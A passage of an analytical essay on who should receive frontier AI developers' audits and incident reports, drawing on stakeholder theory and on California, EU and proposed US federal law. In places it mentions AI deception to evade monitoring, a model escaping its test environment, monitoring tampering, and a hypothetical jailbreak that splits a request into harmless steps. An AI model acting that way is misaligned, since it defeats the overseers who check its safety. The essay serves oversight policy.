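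The salience model is a poor guide to who should see the records. It gives the injured person and the extortionist equal priority because each has two attributes. Mitchell, Agle and Wood offered salience as a description of what managers do, and including legitimacy does not make it a justification, because they define legitimacy by what people perceive as proper. Someone whose injury nobody has yet connected to an AI model has no perceived legitimacy. Urgency is also a poor test of whether someone has a claim, since a valid claim may be able to wait until next year.

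The model is also circular if a company uses it to decide who gets access. An injured person who cannot see the records will struggle to bring a lawsuit or interest a newspaper. She lacks power as a result, so the company does not show her the records.

In *Stakeholder Legitimacy* (2003), the American business ethicist Robert Phillips distinguished moral from strategic reasons for considering stakeholders. A company owes a special duty of fairness to its *normative* stakeholders, such as employees, customers and investors, because it has accepted their contributions to a cooperative enterprise. *Derivative* stakeholders, such as competitors, activists and the press, have no such claim. Managers must consider them only because they can help or hurt the company and its normative stakeholders, so an extortionist could be at most a derivative stakeholder.

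This distinction doesn't fit the injured bystander well. She contributed nothing to the company, so she isn't a normative stakeholder either. Phillips would say that the company still owes her whatever it owes any human being, including a duty not to harm her. That seems right, but then her claim to an account rests on the harm, and the word "stakeholder" adds nothing to it. People whose writing helped train the model have a better case for being normative stakeholders, since the company did take their contribution, though mostly without asking.

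### Whether leverage is needed anyway

A defender of leverage could reply that outsiders who cannot hurt the company cannot hold it to account, whatever the moral merits of their claim. Keohane comes close to this view when he writes that "true accountability requires that outsiders be able to impose costs on insiders". Bovens set a slightly weaker condition, a real possibility of consequences.

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board, which controlled the company and was supposed to put its public mission ahead of profit, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff threatened to resign, investors pressed for his return, and within days he was back and most of the board had gone. Cohen and Suzor note that the board had formal authority over the business, but employees and financial partners, most visibly Microsoft, made it give in. They also fault the board for giving no clear and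 persuasive reasons, which made the dismissal look arbitrary.

The episode supports the reply in one respect, since formal authority did little for people who could not withstand the other side's threats. But winning through leverage doesn't show that the winners were right, and the public, in whose interest the board was supposed to act, had no leverage. Perhaps Altman should have stayed, but Microsoft's wanting him to is a weak reason to think so.

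Publicity can go wrong in the same way. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, an oil installation in the North Sea, and alleged that it held 5,000 tons of oil. The campaign badly hurt Shell's reputation, but Greenpeace later admitted that its figure was far too high, and an independent certification body broadly confirmed Shell's estimate.

So the reply shows that someone in the system must be able to punish the developer, but not that the developer owes an account to those who already can. Lawmakers partly decide who has that power. California gave its Attorney General the power to seek penalties, and it could also have given injured people a right to sue for them. Field experiments can test how much the threat of punishment adds to an inspection, but who should be able to make that threat is a moral and political question.

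Access can be useful even to outsiders who cannot punish the developer. A hospital can act on a warning, and an injured person can pass what she knows to a prosecutor. Mitchell, Agle and Wood describe a similar case after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in 1989. Local residents had urgent and legitimate claims but little power, so they depended on the state government and the courts to take up their cause.

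### What delegated authority adds

The delegation model instead ranks outsiders by their place in a chain of delegated authority, rather than by how much pressure they can exert. Voters authorise a legislature, which authorises a regulator. Shareholders entrust their money to directors, who appoint managers. Legislatures, regulators and shareholders therefore come first, and everyone else learns what they choose to pass on. This makes it clear whom to ask and whom to blame, and the mandate supplies the standard for judging their conduct. It also limits how many people can claim access. Grant and Keohane observe that if being affected were enough, everyone who buys petrol could claim a part in OPEC's deliberations.

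The two chains justify different kinds of access. Shareholders can demand that directors account for their use of shareholders' money, including safety failures that might cost the company a great deal. A regulator gets its authority from the public, so its claim extends to failures that cost the company nothing. If a state required a licence to train frontier models, it would become a delegator itself, because developers would need its permission and have to meet its terms. California's frontier law requires published frameworks and incident reports but not a licence.

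Milton Friedman made the best-known case for putting shareholders first in *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970), and his argument rests on delegation. He argued that a manager is the owners' employee, so a manager who spends their money on social causes is in effect taxing them and deciding how to use the revenue, which is a job for elected governments. The philosopher Elaine Sternberg concluded in *The Defects of Stakeholder Theory* (1997) that a business accountable to everyone is accountable to no one. The economist Michael Jensen argued in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001) that stakeholder theory gives managers several goals and no rule for trading them off, so nobody can tell whether they have done well.

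Freeman replied that stakeholders' interests can mostly be made to coincide. In a passage that ForHumanity quotes, he says that great companies endure because they get those interests "aligned in the same direction". ForHumanity complains that the focus on share prices has turned boards from independent checks into advisers to management. Neither point helps much when an audit finds a dangerous flaw a week before a lucrative release, because the interests then conflict, and even a board fully independent of management could care only about the shareholders.

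Jensen and Sternberg objected to making directors balance everyone's interests when they run the company. That objection does not apply when a regulator reads an incident report or the company warns some hospitals, because the directors' objective stays the same. Jensen left it to government to deal with the harms that companies impose on others, and Friedman wanted companies to seek profit within the rules and without deception. A government cannot write sensible rules about harms it has never heard of, so the shareholder view supports a good deal of access for regulators. It supports much less access for researchers and affected communities, except where keeping them informed is good for business.

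### People who authorised nobody

Now suppose the hospital is in Ghana and the developer is in California. The patient has no vote in California and owns no shares in the developer. Under the delegation model, nobody in either chain has to answer to her, even though the AI model may be the reason she didn't get an operation. Her position is not unusual. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that a handful of corporations in the United States, China and Europe dominate AI development, while its long-term consequences will be global.

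Grant and Keohane accept the objection. Multinational firms, like states, acquired their power without authorisation from anything like the world's population, so anyone who looks for accountability only where power has been delegated will overlook them. Good democratic control at home can even make matters worse for foreigners. In 2005, governments answerable to their own voters in rich countries paid farm subsidies that were seven times as large as all official development aid and severely harmed very poor countries. Californian officials might likewise go easy on a company that employs many Californians.

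The patient's own government could regulate the developer's sales in Ghana. That works for the European Union because companies do not want to lose its market, but a small country has much less to bargain with, and the attackers may be using the model from another country. Reputational pressure helps somewhat. Nike had not necessarily broken any law when activists attacked it, so companies can be held to shared standards without a treaty or a delegated mandate. Poor countries also made some progress on farm subsidies, but they needed both to appeal to principles that rich countries had preached and to refuse to sign trade agreements without concessions.

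Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, finds a similar lack of authorisation among AI developers themselves. They write the rules for what their models will and will not do, and these rules shape what people everywhere can say and find out. A company can copy the forms of public institutions, as Meta did with its court-like Oversight Board for reviewing content decisions. Abiri argues that this may improve how the company decides but cannot explain why it should have the power to decide. He wants public law to bind such rulebooks and people who object to a decision to get an impartial review. But he is concerned with whether the public *recognises* power as rightful. People can be wrong about that, so public acceptance of a forum would not prove that it was the right one.

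### Making decisions contestable

Cohen and Suzor try to give affected people some leverage without requiring them to have authorised anybody. They call a governance system contestable if it lets the public challenge decisions and responds when they do. They define the public as outsiders who are affected by a company's products, depend on them or have an interest in how the company deploys them. This definition is nearly as broad as Freeman's.

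They contrast this with consultation. Anthropic, for example, recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for the "constitution" that guides its Claude models. In such exercises the company normally picks the questions and decides what to do with the answers. Sternberg would recognise the problem that a company listening to everyone on its own terms can choose the advice it likes.

Cohen and Suzor set three conditions for contestability. People must be able to organise, because a single complainant seldom has the money or expertise to take on a company. Power must be divided among several bodies that check one another, and people inside the company who are supposed to object must be protected from dismissal. Outsiders also need information that the company does not control. For this, Cohen and Suzor propose published audit reports with limited redactions, restrictions on auditors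 selling other services to the same client, public incident databases, and a right to request company documents in the public interest, modelled on freedom of information laws.

Their best example is Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. Campaigners combined complaints to the department with a social media campaign, and a whistleblower helped to start the press coverage. Class actions, an Ombudsman's investigation, Senate inquiries and a Royal Commission followed. According to Tallberg and colleagues, the government had to rescind 400,000 wrongly issued debts. No single route had to be sufficient. But a government ran the scheme, and it answered to a parliament and kept records that inquiries could demand. The victims also learned from debt notices that something had happened, whereas the patient in Ghana would get no such notice.

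Cohen and Suzor present their proposals as starting points for experiment, and say that different decisions should be open to different publics to different degrees. The right to request documents shows why. If a hospital group asked for the audit of a model that is good at hacking, the developer could refuse on security grounds. Cohen and Suzor would let outsiders challenge such a refusal and would use random audits to check whether companies handle requests honestly. Whoever reviewed the refusal would have to read the whole audit, understand it and keep it secure, and most of the people with a right to complain could do none of this.

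## Competence, secrecy and acting through representatives

There are serious objections to giving the hospital patient an audit, however strong her claim to it. She may not understand it, it may contain trade secrets or other people's personal data, and it may help the attackers. These objections mostly concern how much detail she should receive and who should look at it on her behalf.

### Whether outsiders could use the material

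Even a simple test score is easy to misread. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of one model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and another that answers 87. The difference may be chance, because the first model could plausibly score anywhere from 74% to 89% on a different set of similar questions.

Audits can also mislead readers when every sentence in them is true. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which someone treats a finding about one part of a company as a finding about the whole. An auditor might establish that the flagship product is well controlled while the company's staff use a riskier version internally. A patient who read that audit would be wrongly reassured. She also could not easily learn to read it properly, because the necessary expertise is scarce and dispersed.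 In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) doubted that any single team had all of it, and thought only a few government bodies might have the knowledge to assess biological weapons risks.

People who cannot interpret an audit themselves can have a representative read it for them, just as patients are entitled to a diagnosis even though they do not interpret their own scans. Experts face uncertainty too. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to know whether test results mean much outside the test. If that kind of uncertainty disqualified a reader, it would also disqualify the developer's own directors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises a related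 worry about the developer's staff. It surveys existing and proposed audit schemes and finds none that would check whether the people building the systems understand them.

### Trade secrets and personal data

A developer's most valuable property is information, which it cannot take back once a rival has copied it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, cite estimates that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months. A competitor who learned these algorithms from a leaked audit would save a lot of money. Training data may also include private information about third parties, and privacy law may restrict sharing it with an auditor, even confidentially.

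Disclosure could also make companies less careful. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) accept that a company forced to publish its weaknesses may not look as hard for them. They add that if a company revealed it was devoting much more computing power to its own AI research, competitors might feel they had to speed up too.

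These are reasons to control copies, but much weaker reasons to refuse inspection. Companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors and possible buyers. Brundage and colleagues describe the "clean rooms" used in mergers, isolated spaces where a few people examine confidential files without taking them away. Developers can also supply samples instead of whole datasets, or publish ratios instead of raw figures. Inspectors who work on site see more than they need to, sometimes by accident, so *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests supervising them, limiting what they take away and making them wait before joining a competitor.

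Developers sometimes keep secrets for reasons that don't deserve protection. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer may want to hide its training data to avoid copyright claims, or to make it unclear which version of a model the evaluators tested. Personal data is a separate case, because the privacy belongs to the customers and the company should not waive it for them. Inspectors can usually work with records that replace names with codes.

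### Help for attackers

Some findings are dangerous to publish. ISED warns that if evaluators published everything about how they got past a model's safeguards, they would give the public a "step-by-step adversarial playbook". Tests of whether a model can help make weapons may contain instructions for making them.

Each additional reader of a finding makes a leak more likely. If, for illustration, each reader had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of a leak would be about 1% with ten readers and 63% with a thousand. The benefit grows much more slowly, since few of the extra readers could do anything with the working attack code. And as Anderljung and colleagues noted, the spread of a model, or of the information needed to build one, can be irreversible.

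This argument is the hardest of the three to answer, but it applies to particular details such as prompts, code and test questions. ISED recommends that evaluators withhold a dangerous dataset but describe how they built and validated it, perhaps with invented examples. If everything is withheld, attackers may still find the flaw on their own, and a hospital that hasn't heard about it will not repair its systems. The danger therefore justifies removing some details and delaying the release of others, but it seldom justifies pretending that there was no finding.

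### When an expert becomes a representative

The usual answer to all three objections is to let a few competent and trustworthy people inspect on everyone else's behalf. They can read the logs and be bound to secrecy, and there are too few of them to leak much. But an expert who is given access does not represent the patient merely because the patient would benefit from the expert's work.

The people affected, or a body entitled to act for them, must give a representative a mandate that sets out the task. Otherwise inspectors will look at whatever interests them or suits the company. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), a paper co-written by Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, notes that industry proposals for outside assessment mostly concern catastrophic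 risks and may miss harms to civil rights. An inspector could assess catastrophic risks very well and still never examine why someone was wrongly refused welfare.

As the patient's representative, the inspector must also report back to her side, because she is no better off if only the company hears the findings. Her side must be able to remove the inspector. If the inspector is a trustee in Grant and Keohane's sense, it can do so for negligence or dishonesty but not for unwelcome conclusions.

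Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke auditors' accreditation. They model it on the American board that has overseen company auditors since the Enron accounting scandal. Several governments would appoint and remove its members. This would help the patient in Ghana only if Ghana's government were among them, or if another of these governments took up her interests.

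Finally, the inspector must be independent of the developer. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recount that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and overlooked signs of fraud. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, thinks the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis are the better warning. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency refused the top rating, the bank could go to another. Government certification of the agencies did not solve this problem.

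Scholl expects the same from private AI verifiers that governments license but developers choose. According to Jefferson Public Radio (*'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026), California passed laws in 2026 to set standards for such verifiers and register evaluators.

A proposal by the computer scientist Deb Raji, described in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), comes closer to real representation. Her auditors have no contract with the company and often represent a group that an algorithm has harmed. An oversight board would certify them, and a regulator would get them the data. Raji had in mind cases such as facial recognition leading to a wrongful arrest, where the auditor needs little information that would be dangerous if leaked. If every affected group could appoint its own auditor to examine a model's hacking ability, many more people would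 see dangerous information, and a leak would be more likely.

### Designs for inspection

The early proposals described a good inspector without saying much about whom the inspector worked for. Anderljung and colleagues (2023) gave six requirements under the name ASPIRE:

- Access to the models and to information about them.
- A searching attitude, so that inspectors hunt for unknown problems instead of completing a checklist.
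- Proportionality, meaning more scrutiny for riskier models.
- Independence from the developer.
- Resources, including enough time and computing power.
- Expertise in AI and in specialised fields such as biosecurity.

ASPIRE's account of independence is the part that has held up best. Under it, the developer has to give up some control over who the inspectors are, what they earn, what questions they ask and how, what they can see, and what happens to the results. In October 2026, developers and evaluators still disagreed about what to make public. ASPIRE says much less about how affected people would instruct or replace an inspector.

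*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, mainly American ones in fields such as aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and finance, and draws from them a three-step procedure for deciding who should do the inspecting. Policymakers first assess how critical the audit is, which depends on the size and uncertainty of the risk, the difficulty of checking the company's claims and the sensitivity of the information. They then ask who has the staff, skills and access for the work, or could acquire them efficiently, and finally pick the type of auditor that fits.

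For advanced AI, they concluded that public bodies should take a direct part in critical safety tests that look inside a model. Private firms under public supervision could handle most governance and security audits, along with standard tests of a model's answers. A country like the United States might need hundreds of public staff. The nine cases show who audits each industry but not how well the audits work, so the procedure is more a summary of existing practice than proof of what succeeds. Still, it gives the patient a representative with a public mandate for the tests that matter most to her.

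Brundage and colleagues (2026) considered how much an inspection can establish. The costs below are their very rough estimates for each of their four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | The model's answers, and some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment |
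| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, safety records, staff in several departments | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, and any process or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, with short-notice inspections by several teams | Wholly new methods of evasion |

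Outsiders can use the access level to judge how much weight an audit's conclusion deserves. "We found no evidence that the system can help with new cyberattacks" means fairly little after three weeks at level 1, and much more at level 3. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should count the refusal against it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) examines how much access auditors need, which is partly a matter for experiment.

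The scheme's rules on independence get stricter as the level rises, but the company may fund its own audit at any level below 3. This is awkward for representation, because the public has to rely on such audits until level 3 becomes feasible.

Evaluators also need to keep some information secret. Bucknall and colleagues express this with sets. Let *M* be the developer that owns the model and *E* the evaluator. P_M is the information that *M* wants to keep from *E*, and R_E is the information that *E* needs from *M*. A privacy problem exists if these overlap (P_M ∩ R_E is not empty). It becomes a *mutual* privacy problem if P_E ∩ R_M is also not empty, meaning that the developer needs information that the evaluator wants to keep from it.

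Model weights are a simple example of the first overlap, and test questions can produce the second. A developer may not need to see the questions, but it wants to be sure the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits. If it checks by watching the evaluator's work, it sees the questions and could train the model to pass those tests without making it any safer, much as Volkswagen programmed cars to reduce emissions when they detected an official test.

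Bucknall and colleagues suggest cryptographic guarantees, secure hardware, or a neutral intermediary who can see both sides. An early demonstration of the hardware approach could run only standard benchmarks, and it still revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Having inspectors work on the developer's own machines presumably makes the developer's secrets safer but the inspectors' tests easier for the developer to observe.

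There is a case against giving evaluators so much privacy. After one outside audit, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more information and accept that they will sometimes rediscover what the company already knew. They are more persuaded by the objection that the public cannot judge tests it never sees. This is another reason for the public to want someone overseeing evaluators, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could vet them.

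### One finding and four audiences

ISED and Brundage et al. both recommend giving different audiences different amounts of detail. In a hypothetical case, an inspector discovers that a model will write working code to attack an old type of hospital records server if a forbidden request is broken into harmless-looking steps. The method works in 34 of 50 attempts, so the true success rate is probably between 54% and 79%. Logs show that two customers have already tried it. The developer is told immediately because it has to fix the safeguard, which it expects to take three weeks.

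| Audience | What it receives | What is missing | How it learns of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | Prompts, attack code, all 50 results, software versions, the failed safeguard, customer logs | Customers' names | Codes stand in for the names |
| Regulator | Success rate, software versions, the failed safeguard, signs of misuse, repair date | Prompts and attack code, which its specialists can view on site | A list of every cut, with reasons |
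| Hospitals and the server's maker | Software versions, how to recognise an attack, what to repair and by when | Also the safeguard's design and the customer logs | A notice at each cut, and a contact at the regulator |
| Public | The kind of weakness, its seriousness, whether anyone has fixed it, the assurance level | Also the name of the software, until the repair | A notice, and the inspector's opinion of whether the cuts matter |

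Each audience's version of the report leaves out information that the audience could not use, or that would do more harm than good if shared with it. The hospitals can repair a server without seeing the prompts. Some regulators would want the whole report, and Brundage and colleagues would give it to them in some cases.

A notice where text was cut is the simplest way to show that something is missing. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) proposes this for a different kind of record, a receipt showing which model and tools produced an answer. Users would see short labels, while auditors would also see which fields were withheld from other readers, and why. But readers cannot tell from a notice whether the missing part would have changed their minds. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want the evaluator to state whether any cut is material to the report's conclusions. Brundage and colleagues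 would have the auditor attest that a published summary is fair, and would send disputes over cuts to arbitration.

The inspector may also have had too little access to judge the system. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) makes "inadequate access" the lowest of four ratings. If auditors could not see enough to judge one stage of a system's development, the whole system gets that rating, so a company cannot offset withheld access with good ratings on other stages.

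None of this helps if the developer or the regulator leaves out a finding altogether, because there is then no cut to mark. Numbering the findings would partly solve this, since a jump from finding 13 to finding 15 in the public report would at least prompt someone to ask about 14. An attacker could also learn where to start looking from a notice such as "details of hospital records software withheld". The public notice could instead say only that the inspector had withheld details of a weakness in the safeguards against hacking, and give a date for their release. Once the hospitals have repaired their servers, the regulator could publish the name of the software, and anyone could then check whether the earlier summary had been fair.

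## What laws and treaties grant, and to whom

Lawmakers in several places have already decided who receives a developer's audits and incident reports, and the US Congress is considering a bill that would decide it nationally. These texts are good evidence of what governments think they can administer, but weaker evidence of who should have access, partly because the companies helped shape some of them. Rebecca Kern reports in *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws.

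### What a developer has to report

Nobody can read a report that the company never had to write, so the definition of an incident matters as much as the list of recipients. Senate Bill 53, California's frontier AI law, defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
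- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists several exclusions, such as harm from a model combined with other software, if the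 model did not materially contribute to it.

If criminals directed a model, step by step, to write code that shut down a hospital's records system, and 30 patients were seriously injured as a result, the developer would probably have nothing to report in California. Thirty injuries is below the threshold, and even 300 might not be enough, because cyber weapons are not on California's list and the criminals were supervising the model. In the European Union, a single death or serious harm to one person's health can make an incident serious, even if the AI system led to it only indirectly. California's definition is broader than the EU's for models that deceive their developers, but much narrower for harm to people like these patients.

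The FRONTIER Act, the bill before Congress, uses nearly the same four events, with important changes. Theft of weights and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, and help with a cyber weapon could create a catastrophic risk. The attack on the hospital would still need more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, gave an example of a harmless-looking failure she wanted to bring into the open, a model that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. California requires a report of a breakout like that only if someone is hurt or the model's deception meets the fourth test.

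Critics also object, more broadly, that the Californian definition leaves out environmental damage, disinformation and discrimination, and that the law does not cover systems governments use to score people and deny them services (CalMatters, 2025). Such a law would not have helped the Australians who received wrongful debt notices under Robodebt. The frontier laws give people who suffer serious but thinly spread harms no claim to information, however strong their claim would be under the all-affected principle. A legislature can still reasonably deal with mass casualties in one statute and discrimination in another.

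### The American states

California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports through the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency, within 24 hours, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The law does not require the developer to warn the people in danger. The authority would presumably warn them, but only if it understood the threat and knew whom to call.

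Large developers must also send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. They give officials information about systems customers have not used, which outsiders could not get by testing public products.

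The public can report incidents too, although officials need not review the reports. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page also invites comments on what should count as a frontier model or a frontier developer, which could modestly influence whom the law covers. Individuals may respond without belonging to an organisation.

The law also protects whistleblowers, on whom outsiders often depend, if they are employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Employees in other roles who find the same evidence get less protection from this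 law, though other Californian whistleblower rules may cover them.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. It also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. With Senate Bill 315, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of whether developers comply with their frontier safeguards, beginning in 2028. California's 2026 laws cover the standards and registration of verifiers and evaluators.

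All these states mostly follow the delegation model, in which an office reads the reports and a prosecutor sues on the voters' behalf. But the public also has a right to send in reports, because bystanders may know something useful.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the main role to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Office, and to national authorities as appropriate, "without undue delay". The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

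The Code of Practice for these models, which developers sign voluntarily, sets reporting deadlines. A signatory must file its first report within two days if a model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as theft of the model's weights, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It must then update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. It must also look for incidents in police and media reports and research papers, and tell users and other third parties about any direct reporting channels.

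The Office also receives each signatory's full safety report on a model. Signatories publish a summary only so far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Each signatory first judges how much it needs to publish, but the Office has the full report and can disagree. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, order changes or withdrawal, and impose fines.

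The AI Act gives businesses that build products on someone else's model stronger rights than any other group outside government. They are entitled to documentation of what the model can and cannot do, and Article 89 lets them complain to the AI Office if they state the facts and explain why they think the developer broke the rules. They have these rights mostly because they cannot meet their own legal duties without understanding the model inside their product. In Phillips's terms, they are also normative stakeholders.

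Other people can use Article 85, which lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think somebody has infringed the Act. The complainant does not have to be a victim. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the complainant has no right under the Act to a decision or a copy of anything. These authorities mainly enforce the rules on finished AI systems, and only the Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models. So if a patient suspects that a developer hid an incident, the authority she complains to may be unable to act on it itself.

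People subject to certain high-risk decisions, such as a refusal of welfare, have a right to an explanation from the organisation that made the decision, but not from the model's developer.

Confidentiality rules cover nearly everyone who handles this material. Officials and experts must protect trade secrets and source code, and may request only what they strictly need. The Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement with those regulators that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Ghana's regulator could in principle use such an agreement to learn about a model that harmed Ghanaian patients, but only if Ghana had one and the Commission or a member state chose to share the information.

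### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give information to more audiences than any law in force. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. If the bill has not passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

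The provisions below come from the July text, which is already under revision. It defines a "large" developer as one that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

**The public** would get a large developer's safety framework and a report on each new model. The developer would also be audited each year on whether it had followed its framework, and would have to publish a redacted copy of the audit and a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving it. Very large developers would have to do the same with reports by licensed verifiers. Members of the public could also report incidents confidentially, but, as in California, officials could choose not to review these reports.

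**Auditors** of large developers would see unredacted records and could interview staff. The developer could require them to work on its premises and restrict their notes. It could not tie their fees to the audit's result, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other.

**Licensed verifiers** would have the harder job of judging whether a very large developer's safeguards are adequate. A company can pass a compliance audit by faithfully following a weak framework, and verification is meant to catch the weakness. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Like the group totals in the worked example about hospitals and paying users, it adds everything together and does not measure whether the people who bear the risk also receive the benefits.

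Verifiers would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the company at the same time. The company would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it will respond to the recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. This comes close to Bovens's second stage of accountability, with a company answering to someone who can reject its answer. If a verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

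The developer would still choose which licensed verifier to hire, as banks once chose their rating agencies. To limit this conflict of interest, the bill would let the government revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, would also report every year on verifiers' independence. Whether these measures are enough probably depends on how often the government revokes licences.

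**The federal government** would get the most. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive incident reports within 72 hours and quarterly summaries of the risk from internal use. On a referral or on his own initiative, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Each violation could cost $10 million a day. The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so a company could be under a provisional order for weeks before the public found out.

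The July text is inconsistent about compliance audits. One clause gives the Under Secretary access to a redacted report, while another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. The federal Attorney General gets only the redacted audit but could demand a verifier's full report.

**State attorneys general** who opted in would receive incident reports and audit findings and could sue for up to $1 million per violation per day. Their suits would have to wait if the federal Attorney General sued over the same conduct. If they thought a redaction in a verifier's report was too broad, they could ask the Under Secretary to review it.

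That last power partly fills a gap that *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) found in a federal framework proposed by OpenAI. Under that framework, the company would have written its own report and decided what to withhold, and nobody would have been responsible for judging contested redactions. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, wanted developers to file a confidential full version with a regulator so that someone could check it for completeness. The FRONTIER Act allows such a check, but only officials may request one. A hospital group that suspected a company of hiding a relevant weakness would have to persuade an attorney general to make the request.

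**Injured people** appear mainly as possible plaintiffs against verifiers, and the bill would make it difficult for them to win. A licensed verifier would be immune from suit over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The plaintiff could not obtain the verifier's documents until the court had dealt with any early motion to dismiss. Without such protection, few organisations would accept the work, because one disaster could bankrupt them. But the people with the most at stake would lose a source of leverage over the verifier meant to protect them.

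Freedom of information requests would not help much either. The bill exempts verifiers' reports and supporting material from the federal Freedom of Information Act. It does not exempt incident reports, but it restricts them to staff who need to see them, and the Act's existing exemption for confidential business information would probably cover much of their content.

Employees would have less protection under the bill than in California. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post, points out that an employee could send in a report, but nothing in the bill would stop the company from dismissing her for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue for reporting violations, which is slightly too strong because anybody could use the public incident channel. The sponsors' June draft, the Great American AI Act, had included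 whistleblower protections.

### Federal preemption

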